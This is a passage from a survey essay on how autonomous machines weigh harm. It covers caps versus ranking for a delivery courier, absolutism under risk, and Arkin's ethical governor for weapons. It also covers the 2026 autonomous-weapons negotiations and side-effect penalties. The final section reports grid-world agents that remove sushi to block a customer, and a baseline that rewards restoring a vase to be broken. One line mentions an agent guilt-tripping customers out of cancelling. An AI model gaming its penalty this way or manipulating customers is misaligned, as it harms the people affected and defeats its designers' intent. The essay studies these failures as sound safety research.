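Suppose 50,000 of the trips carry blood. Under a cap on each trip, every trip goes by route B. Under the fleet cap, the operator can send the blood by A, 450,000 other parcels by B and the remaining 500,000 by C. The expected injuries are 5, 4.5 and 0.5, a total of 10. The blood arrives four minutes sooner, and the fleet's average journey rises from 14 minutes to 17.8. This seems a sensible use of the allowance, but half of the expected injuries fall on people who live along route A, which carries only a twentieth of the traffic.

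*Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (2023) observes that research on ethical planning usually treats doing the right thing as following a set of rules in every scenario, and rarely frames its concerns in terms of fairness. The residents of route A are an example of why fairness matters, and a further cap for each street would protect them. A similar question of fairness arises within a single trip when a car divides risk among the people around it.

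The two caps also differ as the business grows: if the number of trips doubles, a cap on each trip permits twice as many injuries, while a fixed cap on the fleet requires trips to become safer on average. A fleet cap needs someone to keep a running total, and it can produce odd results near the end of the year, when one courier may have to take route C because others have used up the allowance.

Even for one trip, a cap on expected harm can permit more than its author intended. A cap of 55 in 1,000,000 rules out always taking route A, but the planner could toss a coin to choose between A and B. The average risk is then exactly 55 in 1,000,000, and the average journey takes 12 minutes, two fewer than B. Constrained Markov decision processes often have optimal policies that randomize in this way. Pedestrians on route A still face the full risk of 1 in 10,000 whenever the courier takes that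 route, so the cap protects them only if the developer applies it to each route the courier might take.

### Ranking

A planner that ranks harm above the task chooses the policy with the lowest expected harm, and compares times only when policies tie on harm. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order, because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. The courier takes route C, unless it can stay in the garage, in which case it stays because that injures nobody on the road.

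Many researchers in reinforcement learning assume that a designer can express any goal as a single number to maximise. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), motivated partly by safety, sets out axioms that lead to lexicographic objectives instead. Under such an objective, even the smallest gain in the first priority outweighs a large gain in the second. In the courier's case, no finite weight on injury would have this effect in all circumstances. At a weight of a million minutes per injury, C scores best of the present three routes, but B would score best if C took 24 minutes.

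Strict ranking violates continuity, an axiom of the standard theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Suppose a quick, harmless delivery is better than a slow, harmless one, which is better than a delivery that injures someone. A strict ranking rejects the quicker delivery if it adds any chance of injury, however small. Continuity implies that some chance of injury is small enough to accept for the sake of the quicker delivery, and anyone who drives to a shop for a pint of milk seems to accept this.

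Two routes almost never have exactly the same estimated risk, so a strict ranking would hardly ever take time into account. A common remedy is to stop comparing harm once it falls below a threshold. If the courier treats all risks up to 1 in 100,000 as equal, B and C tie and it takes B, as it would under a cap. When no route meets both the threshold and the deadline, a courier that uses a ranking still selects a route, which the capped courier could not do. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000,000 and a deadline of 20 minutes, it takes C and arrives two minutes late if it ranks harm above punctuality, and takes B if it ranks punctuality first.

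In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at nuTonomy, a driverless-car company, designed their method around that advantage. They argued that a car must choose the least catastrophic option even when every outcome is terrible. In their system, a rule is a function that measures how badly a course of events violates some requirement. The rule against hitting people, for example, could measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car unable to avoid a collision would still brake as hard as it could. A rulebook is a set of rules in which some rank above others. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates a higher-ranking rule less.

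A rulebook does not have to rank every pair of rules. If the courier's rulebook has one rule for injuries and another for time, and ranks neither above the other, none of the three routes is better than the rest. Routes A and B, for instance, each do better on a different rule, so the rulebook does not rank one route above the other. Censi and colleagues see this freedom as useful because regulators can fix the important priorities and leave the others to manufacturers. Their framework also lets developers combine rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, so a rulebook can weigh some considerations while ranking others.

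In one of their tests on a research platform, the planner's input showed two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, each approaching at 1 metre per second. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could slow by at most 3.5 metres per second every second, so it needed nearly 13 metres to stop. With a single rule for all collisions, the planner chose to swerve into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because the longer path gave the car more room to brake. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, it chose to stay in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way.

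The result shows that engineers can predictably change a car's conduct by reordering two rules, but the second ordering is hard to defend in general. Because the ranking is strict, the car would accept a violent crash that was someone else's fault to avoid even the gentlest bump that was its own fault. In another test, the car crossed a lane boundary to give a parked vehicle more room when clearance ranked above lane-keeping, and stayed in its lane and passed closer when the order was reversed. In 2019 nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would need about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. They put human safety at the top, considered every other priority open to discussion, and said engineers should not settle the most important of them.

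Some agents that reason with explicit principles also use ranking. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes a system by Louise Dennis and colleagues that ranks its ethical principles by importance. When every available plan violates some principle, the system chooses the least unethical one.

Teaching a machine to follow a ranking by trial and error is harder. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed learning algorithms for ranked rewards and proved that they converge on lexicographically optimal policies. They also used the algorithms to impose safety constraints and compared their performance with that of other constrained methods. Thresholds add further difficulties. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, report that earlier methods had no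 theoretical guarantees and sometimes failed to reach the goal. One reason is that the Bellman equation, on which much of reinforcement learning relies, does not apply, because it works out the best action from the current state alone. A courier with a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the trip should drive more cautiously in the second half if it used most of the allowance in the first, so its best action also depends on how it got there. Tercan and Prabhu propose fixes and a new algorithm, which they tested on benchmark problems and say may address these concerns.

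### The weight implied by a cap

A designer who sets a cap may hope to avoid putting a price on injuries. Mathematically, the price comes back as a Lagrange multiplier, a number that turns a constraint into a penalty. To find the fastest policy under the cap $c$, one can instead minimise

$$t(\pi)+\lambda\,\bigl(h(\pi)-c\bigr)$$

with a suitable multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$. Since $c$ is fixed, this is the weighing formula with $\lambda$ in place of $w$. The multiplier measures how many minutes the courier would save, per additional expected injury, if the designer relaxed the cap slightly.

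If the planner may choose between routes at random, the multiplier is about 44,000 minutes for any cap between the risks of A and B, and about 889,000 minutes for any cap between the risks of B and C. If the cap is exactly 1 in 100,000, every multiplier from 44,000 to 889,000 works, because all of them make B the best route. A critic can therefore fairly say that a courier with this cap behaves as though an injury were worth between one and twenty months.

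If a company's cap on one street implies accepting a month of delay to prevent one injury, and its cap on another implies accepting ten years, the caps are inconsistent. The company could probably prevent more injuries for the same total delay by adjusting both. This is a good reason to calculate the delay per injury prevented that any proposed cap implies, even for people who object to trading injuries against delay.

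The designer's planner and one with a fixed weight agree only while the options stay the same, so their agreement does not show that she was weighing harm all along. If roadworks close route B, a weight of 100,000 minutes gives A a score of 20 and C a score of 22.1, and the weighing courier switches to A, the most dangerous route. A courier that must keep the risk of every trip under 1 in 100,000 takes C. With a fixed weight, the risk to pedestrians varies with the available routes, while with a cap, the rate at which the courier trades time for safety varies instead.

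The cap does not distinguish between routes that satisfy it, even if some are safer for pedestrians. If it is so loose that every route satisfies it, the multiplier is zero, and the planner chooses as if it had no term for injuries. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, the courier takes route A even if a perfectly safe road would take only one second longer. Adding a small weight on injuries alongside the cap would correct this.

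A multiplier that produces the same behavior as a cap also doesn't explain why a harm is wrong. Tarsney makes a similar point about models that give forbidden acts infinite negative value. Such a model may correctly predict that a follower of Kant will refuse to lie, but she doesn't refuse because she thinks lies are infinitely bad. Likewise, a designer may set a cap because she thinks no pedestrian should face more than a certain risk for a stranger's parcel. The matching multiplier follows from that judgment and the layout of the streets.

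### Absolute prohibitions and uncertainty

Real couriers never know that a trip will be harmless. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argued that this kind of uncertainty defeats absolutism, the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they would do. An absolutist has to decide how likely it must be that an act is of the forbidden kind before the prohibition applies. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the argument to every theory that gives some considerations infinite priority over others, and sets out the options:

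1. If any chance is enough, almost everything is forbidden. The courier stays in the garage, and courts can never convict anyone.
2. If only certainty is enough, almost nothing is forbidden, because almost nothing is certain.
3. If the prohibition applies above some threshold, acts that are permissible separately can be forbidden together.

Jackson and Smith illustrate a problem with thresholds using two skiers on separate slopes. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop them only by shooting them. You believe that you may kill a deliberate attacker but must never kill someone who endangers others innocently. Suppose you may shoot only if the chance of killing an innocent person is below 10%, and each skier independently has a 9% chance of being innocent. You may then shoot either skier, considered separately. But the chance that at least one of them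 is innocent is $1-0.91^2$, or about 17%, so you may not shoot both.

A fleet of couriers raises the same problem on a larger scale. If each trip is permissible at a risk of 1 in 100,000, a million trips are almost certain to injure someone, and the operator knows this when it buys the vehicles. An absolutist could apply the risk threshold to the whole series of trips. Huemer replies that this would forbid nearly any large system of criminal justice, since courts will convict some innocent people over millions of trials even with a very cautious standard of proof. Each conviction would make the next one harder to justify if the threshold covered everyone's conduct, while a threshold for each person's own conduct would mean that a juror who had served before needed stronger evidence than a first-time juror.

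*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch 2008) defends thresholds by asking what each individual may object to. Neither skier faces more than a 9% chance of being killed while innocent, so neither has a complaint about what happens to the other. Huemer thinks that limiting the risk to each person leads to worse results. He imagines a soldier who can end a just war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being a non-combatant, or by destroying one of ten cities, chosen by a computer, that each have a million innocent inhabitants. A threshold of 10% per person would allow the soldier to destroy a city but not to shoot the man.

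Huemer's example shows that a threshold for individual risk can't be the only rule, but it could still be used alongside a limit on total harm. The courier fleet needs both for the same reason. A million trips by route A would injure about 100 people, but in a city of a million equally exposed residents, each one's chance of injury is only 1 in 10,000.

Another response, based on double effect, is to limit the absolute prohibition to intended harm, so that it does not apply to the courier's routes. Huemer replies that uncertainty returns when someone intends to harm a person who may be innocent, as with the skiers. He is right, but his reply does not apply to ordinary traffic, where the designer still needs a separate rule for unintended risk.

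Tarsney derives a threshold from stochastic dominance, a weak principle of rational choice that rules out an option if another is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. In his example, a man has tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Keeping a promise ranks above every pleasure, and breaking one ranks below them all. If the chance that he promised is at least 50%, painting dominates going to the game. Below 50%, neither option dominates, so the principle permits him to go. This derivation answers the complaint that any threshold would be arbitrary. But Tarsney acknowledges that 50% is far too lax for a judge deciding whether to punish someone who may be innocent. It is also far too lax for a courier deciding whether to drive at a pedestrian.

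Tarsney treats each shot at the skiers as a separate choice and does not judge the two shots together. Strangely, this means you are not allowed to kill both with a single bullet when the only alternative is to shoot neither, even though you would be allowed to kill them one at a time. He accepts this as a real drawback of his view.

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes a version of ranking for machines that tolerates small risks. The machine calculates how seriously each act is expected to violate its duties, rounds the result to the nearest multiple of some number $n$, and compares acts by the rounded figure. It breaks ties by expected value, which still counts the harm. Suppose the courier rounds to the nearest 1 in 10,000 and its value function puts a modest weight on injuries. Route A's risk stays at 1 in 10,000, the risks of B and C both round to zero, and the courier takes B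 because it is faster. If it rounds to the nearest 1 in 100,000, only C's risk rounds to zero, so the courier takes C. Barrington says that $n$ depends on context, so the choice of $n$ largely determines how much risk the machine will accept, as the choice of a weight or a cap would.

Rounding the expected violation, unlike ignoring small probabilities, still takes account of a small chance of enormous harm. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people is an expected thousand deaths, which does not round to zero, whereas the same chance of killing one person may. To stop a machine from splitting one large risk into many small ones, Barrington suggests rounding more finely after it has already taken some risk. This rule is workable for one journey, but over a courier's whole career it raises the same problem as Huemer's experienced juror, because a courier that has already taken many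 risks could be forbidden a journey that a new one would be allowed to make.

Splitting is a problem even within a single decision. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith (2025) describes a pile of ten million pills, all painkillers except for ten that are poisonous. A friend has a headache, and you may ignore any outcome less likely than one in five million. If "my friend takes a poisoned pill" counts as one outcome, its probability is one in a million, and you must not hand over a pill. If each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in ten million, and you may ignore them all. Similarly, if route A had a hundred crossings with a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 each, a planner that ignored risks below 1 in 100,000 would reject the route when it assessed the whole trip but approve it when it assessed each crossing separately. Smith's solution is to define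 negligible risks by how abnormal an outcome would be, instead of how improbable. An engineer could more simply fix the unit of assessment in advance, but someone would have to defend that choice.

*Action, Deontology, and Risk* (2017) rejects the assumption that deontologists must multiply the badness of a violation by its probability. A person who cannot know whether an act is in her power has different acts to choose from than she would under certainty, rather than the same acts weighted by risk. The courier, for instance, cannot simply choose to arrive without hurting anyone, but it can choose to drive slowly past the school or keep its distance from cyclists. It can be sure of keeping duties about such acts, and traffic law consists largely of them. Whoever sets the speed limit still has to compare risks to decide what it should be.

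Huemer concludes that no consideration should have infinite weight. If a violation that is sure to happen counts against an act with weight $W$, a violation with probability $p$ counts with weight $pW$, and $W$ can be as large as one likes. The weighing planner works this way. Tarsney objects that treating moral reasons like this gives up most of what was distinctive about deontology. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn, in *Absolutism and its Limits*, keep one of deontology's attractions by letting the combined value of minor benefits approach a ceiling, so that no number of cured headaches is worth a life, although curing a headache can still justify a tiny risk of death. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological absolutism and risk*, likewise argue that absolutists can answer their critics within orthodox expected utility theory. For the courier, a ceiling would mean that saving one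 second on each of six million deliveries, or six billion, would never make up for an injury.

Jackson and Smith's argument is decisive against building a courier with a strict ranking or a cap of zero, since every trip carries some risk of harm and the courier would never set out. It is much weaker against a cap above zero if the vehicle's owner has specified whether the cap applies to a crossing, a trip or a year. Such a cap draws an arbitrary line between nearly identical risks, but so do speed limits and blood-alcohol limits, which people have good reasons to keep.

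Barrington also gives a reason for absolute prohibitions that holds even if absolutism is false. Suppose a planner concludes that the best course is to drive through a crowd. Either its designers would want this, or its goals or its model are wrong. If the first possibility has a prior probability of one in a million and the second of one in a hundred, the planner's conclusion is about ten thousand times more likely to be a mistake than to be correct. A prohibition that blocks the plan will therefore almost always improve the machine's conduct, even if crowds are not morally special. The argument works best for acts that are almost never justified. It does not support forbidding route A, which a well-designed courier carrying blood might have good reason to take. Barrington adds that designers must word the prohibition carefully, because a machine forbidden to kill people could still look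 for something equally bad that the wording allows.

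## Proportionality and necessity: collateral harm in war

Armies face the courier's problem in an extreme form, because almost any attack near a town may kill people who take no part in the fighting. The law of war permits some of those deaths. Its main written rules on the subject are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

- Distinction: attackers may aim only at combatants, at civilians who are directly taking part in the fighting, and at military objectives such as tanks and ammunition depots.
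- Proportionality: Article 51(5)(b) forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".
- Precaution: Article 57 requires attackers to verify the target, to choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and to call off an attack that turns out to be disproportionate. If several targets offer a similar advantage, attackers must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

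Distinction forbids harming civilians as a means, and proportionality limits harm to them as a side effect, much as the doctrine of double effect does. The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that the judgment depends on what the attacker could reasonably know beforehand, so a reckless raid may have been illegal even if it killed nobody, and attackers who took care may have acted lawfully even if they killed a family nobody could have detected.

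The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined the protocol. Most lawyers nevertheless regard the ban on disproportionate attacks as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

### Two separate tests

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that incidental civilian harm can be lawful only if the attacker took all feasible precautions and did not expect the harm to be excessive. The first condition requires the harm to be necessary, meaning that the attacker has no less harmful way of reaching the goal. Military lawyers also use "military necessity" more broadly, to mean an army's permission to use whatever lawful force it needs to win.

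An attack can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose an ammunition depot supplies a major offensive, and two caretakers work there during the day. Bombing it at noon would kill them both. Two deaths would probably not be excessive for such a target, so the noon raid passes the proportionality test. But it fails the necessity test, because the attacker could wait until midnight, kill nobody, and lose no military advantage.

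Suppose an army lorry full of blankets is parked beside a block of flats. The only weapon that can reach it would bring down the building and kill forty people. The attack passes the necessity test because the attacker has no less harmful way to destroy the lorry. But it fails the proportionality test, so the attacker has to leave the lorry alone.

In symbols, let $h(a)$ be the expected civilian harm from attack $a$, let $m$ be its military advantage, and let $F$ be the set of feasible attacks that would gain the same advantage. The two tests are

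$$\text{necessity: } h(a)=\min_{b\in F}h(b),\qquad \text{proportionality: } h(a)\le L(m),$$

where $L(m)$ is the most harm that an advantage of $m$ could justify. A planner can apply the necessity test by searching through the options, without deciding how many lives a depot is worth. It cannot apply the proportionality test until somebody supplies $L$, and the protocol gives no formula for it.

The word "feasible" is also open to dispute. A pilot who flies lower can see more clearly who is on the ground, but is easier to shoot down. The philosopher Michael Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that soldiers must accept some extra danger to spare civilians. Flying an uncrewed aircraft lower risks only money, so its owners have a weaker excuse for keeping it high.

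### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology made the best-known attempt to program these rules into a weapon. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes software that sits between the part of a machine that proposes an attack and the hardware that fires. The researchers named it after the governor that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits.

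The governor takes in the proposed attack, intelligence from a military network, and a description of the scene in which each object has a label, such as "combatant", and a degree of certainty. It also has two stores of rules. One holds the laws of war, which nobody can change without special two-key permission, and the other holds the rules of engagement for the current mission. Before the governor considers any attack, lethal force must be authorised and militarily necessary, and someone must have assumed responsibility for it. The governor then works through the following steps:

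1. It checks whether the identification of the target is certain enough for this mission. If not, it withholds fire, and the machine may move to get a better look.
2. It checks every active prohibition, such as the bans on attacking hospitals and on firing outside the mission area. A single violation blocks the attack.
3. It looks for a rule that requires an attack on this kind of target, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged". Without one, it withholds fire even if nothing forbids the attack.
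4. It takes the most effective weapon and tries each release point from which that weapon would destroy the target. It discards any point that would violate a prohibition, estimates the casualties and damage from the others, and keeps the point with the lowest total.
5. It looks up whether that much collateral damage is acceptable for a target of this importance. If it is too much, the governor repeats step 4 with a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, it withholds fire.

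Whenever the governor blocks an attack, it reports the reason so that the operator or the planning software can try something else.

The table for step 5 grades targets from 1 to 5. Grade 1 permits no collateral damage, grade 2 a low level, grades 3 and 4 a medium level, and grade 5 a high level. The table serves as $L(m)$, a cap on harm that rises with the value of the target. Arkin and colleagues say they made up the entries for the demonstration.

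They tested the governor in a simulation of an unmanned aircraft with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs. In one scenario, the aircraft found enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. Its control software proposed an attack, but the governor blocked it because a rule protected cultural landmarks. If the funeral had been in an open field, the rule would not have applied, and any civilians beside the soldiers would have counted only in the damage estimate.

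In another scenario, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. The governor rejected release points that would damage either building. It found a release point from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. It permitted the attack because the target's grade allowed limited collateral damage.

This outcome may pass the proportionality test but fail the necessity test. The algorithm starts with the most effective weapon and stops at the first one whose damage is acceptable. In the simulation's invented figures, a bomb had a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and endangered civilians within 2,000 feet. A Hellfire had a 20% chance and endangered civilians within 20 feet, an area 10,000 times smaller. If each missile's success is independent, firing all four would destroy the convoy with probability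 $1-0.8^4$, or about 59%. A commander might reasonably decide that 59% was too low, but the governor never compares the two options because the bomb has already passed.

The simulation shows that software can apply such rules once it has the right labels, but not that a machine can tell a soldier from a shepherd. Arkin and colleagues call accurate identification a major assumption of their research. When the science writer Paul Hyman asked Arkin about the design, Arkin did not know whether the US Defense Department would use it.

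### Objections to automating the judgment

Many critics doubt that anyone can calculate proportionality, because military advantage and civilian lives have no common unit. Suppose an attack would destroy a radar station and kill five civilians, and a careful commander can't say whether that is excessive. The commander will probably be just as unsure about four deaths, even though four would clearly be acceptable if five were exactly the limit on some hidden scale. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz took this pattern, in which a small improvement in one option fails to break an apparent tie, as the mark of incommensurable values.

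People can still judge clear cases without a common unit for lives and blankets. They can see, for example, that forty deaths are too many for the lorry. The statute of the International Criminal Court allows for disagreement about closer cases, since it makes a disproportionate attack a crime only if the attacker knew that the harm would be "clearly excessive". A designer could allow for it too, by having the machine refer doubtful cases to a person. Arkin's table has no entry for referring a case, because it marks every combination of target and damage as either permissible or forbidden. Adding one would answer the objection, but only by leaving the hardest judgments to people.

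A target's value also changes during a campaign. A bridge that is vital on the morning of an offensive may be useless by evening if the army that needed it has retreated. Destroying one of two bridges may achieve nothing unless another unit destroys the other. The governor relies on a grade that somebody assigned earlier, so it could permit civilian deaths for an advantage that no longer exists. An operator could send it new grades by radio, though an enemy can jam the signal. Each grade could instead expire after an hour, but that would remove much of the reason for sending a machine that can operate alone.

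One version of the objection that the judgment belongs to a person is that somebody must answer for a wrongful death, and nobody can if the machine did something its programmer could not foresee. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, replies that the people who deploy the weapon are still responsible, because they know that it may do something unexpected and choose to impose that risk on everyone in the area. This is convincing, since a commander who releases a dangerous dog in a market is to blame even if he did not know whom it would bite.

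Arkin's group also designed a companion program, the "responsibility advisor", to deal with responsibility before a mission begins. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2016) describes the program and discusses what happens when an operator overrides the system. A record of who accepted responsibility makes it easier to hold that person to account later, but it doesn't give them more information at the time of the strike.

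Lack of information is a more serious problem than lack of someone to blame. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users of these weapons probably won't know who or what the weapon will strike, when, or where. Suppose a commander sends a weapon to destroy one of ten tanks. Hitting any of the first nine would kill no civilians, but the tenth is beside a school, where a strike would kill thirty. If the weapon is equally likely to hit any of them, the expected toll is three. Three deaths might not be excessive for a tank, but thirty would be. The commander could therefore approve the mission based on the expected toll and still cause an attack that no commander on the spot should have permitted. To prevent this, either the weapon must assess each strike separately, or its users must confine it to places where every possible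 strike would be acceptable.

Leveringhaus argues that the debate focuses too much on machines that deliberately kill people, and that side-effect harm is the greater moral problem with autonomous weapons. He thinks militaries are more likely to build machines that target tanks, missiles or submarines, since these are easier to recognise. The school example supports his argument, because a weapon can identify the tank perfectly and still kill the children.

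Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that human soldiers also fail at these judgments. Arkin points out that people find it hard to identify legitimate targets in the confusion of battle, and he expects that robots may eventually do better. A robot can hold its fire when it is unsure, since it has no life to protect, and it will not kill out of revenge. Leveringhaus recalls Robert Bales, an American staff sergeant who left his base in Afghanistan without permission and went on a shooting rampage. Prosecutors charged him with murdering seventeen civilians.

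If a machine would kill fewer civilians than the soldiers it replaced, that would be a powerful reason to use it. But Arkin's claim is a prediction, and the governor's simulation gives no evidence for it because it assumed correct identification. Copies of one program will also all make the same mistake whenever they are given the same misleading scene, whereas soldiers' mistakes tend to vary.

### The negotiations in Geneva

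The law of war already applies to autonomous weapons, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. States disagree about whether these weapons need rules of their own, and have debated this for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal.

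On 4 September 2026 the convention's expert group agreed on a set of "elements" for a possible instrument. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarized them at a preparatory meeting, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements affirm that the law of war applies, require human judgment and control, and include measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life.

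They also define the weapons by their capabilities, regardless of what their designers intended. In den Bosch explained in another United Nations transcript that a weapon meets the definition if its users give it a category of targets and it chooses within that category. Attacking a specific group of targets that its users have picked out, such as a particular formation, is not enough. In the ten tanks example, the weapon chooses within a category.

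Several governments accepted the text but limited what it commits them to. Turkey stated that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Russia saw no convincing argument for further restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of control. Austria complained that a few delegations had caused the last-minute deletion of important paragraphs.

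The ICRC had wanted stronger limits. Its August *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and proposed restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Its example of the danger is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but is carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. The restriction would make mistakes about the target less likely, but it would not settle whether the harm around the target is excessive, for example when a tank is beside a school.

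The convention's members met for their five-yearly review in November. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Early on 21 November, the members instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to a binding instrument "is still open" (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one.

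*CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (ABC Color, Paraguay, 2026) names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main opponents of a binding text. In October, 163 states had supported negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. At the end of 2026, the convention still has no protocol on autonomous weapons, so anyone who uses such a weapon near civilians has to follow the same general rules that apply to artillery.

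### What can justify harm in civilian life

Arkin told Robohub that he thought his architecture could also govern service robots, and his laboratory developed a version for health care. *An Evaluation Schema for the Ethical Use of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Christen, Burri et al., 2017), written for Swiss defence procurement, also covers both rescue robots and weapons. It applies one set of criteria to every robot, because any machine that moves among people may hurt someone, and adds a second set for robots whose makers intend them to do harm.

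The necessity test carries over easily to civilian machines. If two roads get the courier to the address at the same time, it should take the safer one. But the result depends on how the sender states the goal. Route A fails the test if the goal is to deliver the parcel, because route C also gets there and endangers fewer people, but it passes if the goal is to deliver the parcel within ten minutes, because only route A is fast enough. A company could make almost any dangerous route "necessary" by setting a tight enough deadline, so applying the test honestly requires asking why the parcel has to arrive within ten minutes.

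Proportionality is harder to transfer, because the law of war counts a military advantage as a benefit whether or not the war is just. An invading army may therefore cause as much incidental harm for a bridge as the defenders may. Jeff McMahan, in *Killing in War* (2009), denies that this is morally right, since an advantage in an unjust war is not a good that could justify killing anyone. The practical defence of the legal rule is that each side usually believes it is in the right, so a rule that bound only the wrongdoers would protect few civilians. A delivery company has no comparable claim to have its goals accepted without question.

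Even in a just war, some benefits seem not to count toward justifying the harm. In "Proportionality in the Morality of War" (2005), Thomas Hurka argued that a war's power to lift the economy out of a recession cannot help to justify the deaths it causes, although ending a recession is certainly good. Similarly, the courier may not drive over a pedestrian lying in the road to deliver one birthday card on time, or even a million.

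But convenience can justify some danger to others, or it would always be wrong to drive to a party. Sending out a courier exposes many people to a small risk, and most of them also receive parcels and expose others to similar risks. They have reason to accept this arrangement if the operator takes reasonable precautions. The pedestrian in the road has no such reason to accept being run over, and by then the courier can avoid hitting her by delivering a card late.

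Delivering blood for a transfusion can justify more danger than delivering a card because the blood protects the patient from the same kind of harm that the courier might cause. The hospital still has to ask whether it could have sent the blood earlier or found some closer to the patient. Police face a similarly strict test outside armed conflict. According to the ICRC's working paper, human rights law allows them to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort.

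Some goals cannot justify even a small harm. The agent that makes customers feel guilty to keep them from leaving brings its company revenue. But the customers were entitled to cancel, so the company cannot count that revenue as a benefit that offsets the pressure.

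## Side effects that nobody listed

Weights on injuries, bans on particular acts and tables of acceptable damage cover only the harms that somebody thought to write down. The courier's designer may remember pedestrians and parked cars but forget that the courier could leave a garden gate open and let a dog run into the road. From about 2016, several research groups tried to prevent such forgotten harms by penalising change itself. If the courier loses points for any lasting change, leaving the gate open lowers its score even though the designer never mentioned gates.

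Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the machine's score for each step as

$$R(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $R$ is the task reward, $s_{t+1}$ is the state after the action, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state that the penalty compares it with. The function $d$ measures how far apart the two states are, and $\beta$ is the amount subtracted from the task reward for each unit of deviation.

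An impact penalty lets the machine make a change if the reward for doing so is greater than the penalty. Suppose that breaking something permanently counts as a deviation of 0.5 and $\beta$ is 10, so the penalty is 5. A robot that could save 2 points by walking through a vase will go around it, but a robot that earns 50 points for making an omelette will still break the egg. A ban on all irreversible actions would also protect the vase, but it would make the omelette impossible.

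### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the machine started work. It causes problems when other things are moving too. Krakovna and colleagues built a grid world, a simulated floor on which an agent moves one square at a time. A conveyor belt in this world carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Once he eats the sushi, the world cannot return to its starting state. Agents with two of the three penalties tested took the dish off the belt to stop him eating it, although this did nothing for their task.

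The penalty can avoid this interference by comparing the current state of the world with the state it would be in now if the machine had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the machine isn't penalized for letting him. But this comparison gives the machine a reason to undo its own good work. In another grid world, a vase is riding along a conveyor belt and will break when it reaches the end. The machine earns 50 points for taking the vase off, and the episode lasts 20 steps.

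Suppose the vase would break on step 4 if nobody touched it. The agent takes it off on step 1 and can then either leave it on the floor or put it back on step 2. If the agent puts it back, the vase breaks on step 6. For simplicity, let the penalty be one point for every step on which the vase is whole in one world and broken in the other.

- Against the starting state, in which the vase is whole, leaving it on the floor costs nothing. Putting it back costs 15 points, for steps 6 to 20.
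- Against the world in which the agent never acted, leaving the vase on the floor costs 17 points, because the vase is whole on steps 4 to 20 when it "should" be broken. Putting it back costs only 2 points, for steps 4 and 5.

The agent keeps its 50 points either way, so the never-acted baseline rewards it for rescuing the vase and then destroying it.

A third baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues call stepwise inaction, is the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action. In its basic form, this baseline misses delayed effects. A vase is still whole just after the agent puts it on the belt, and by the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had skipped its latest action. The fix is to simulate both worlds forward with the agent doing nothing, and penalize any difference that appears later. If the penalty is one point for each action that changes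 whether the vase eventually breaks, the agent loses one point for taking the vase off the belt and another for putting it back.

| Baseline | Leave the vase on the floor | Put it back on the belt |
|---|---|---|
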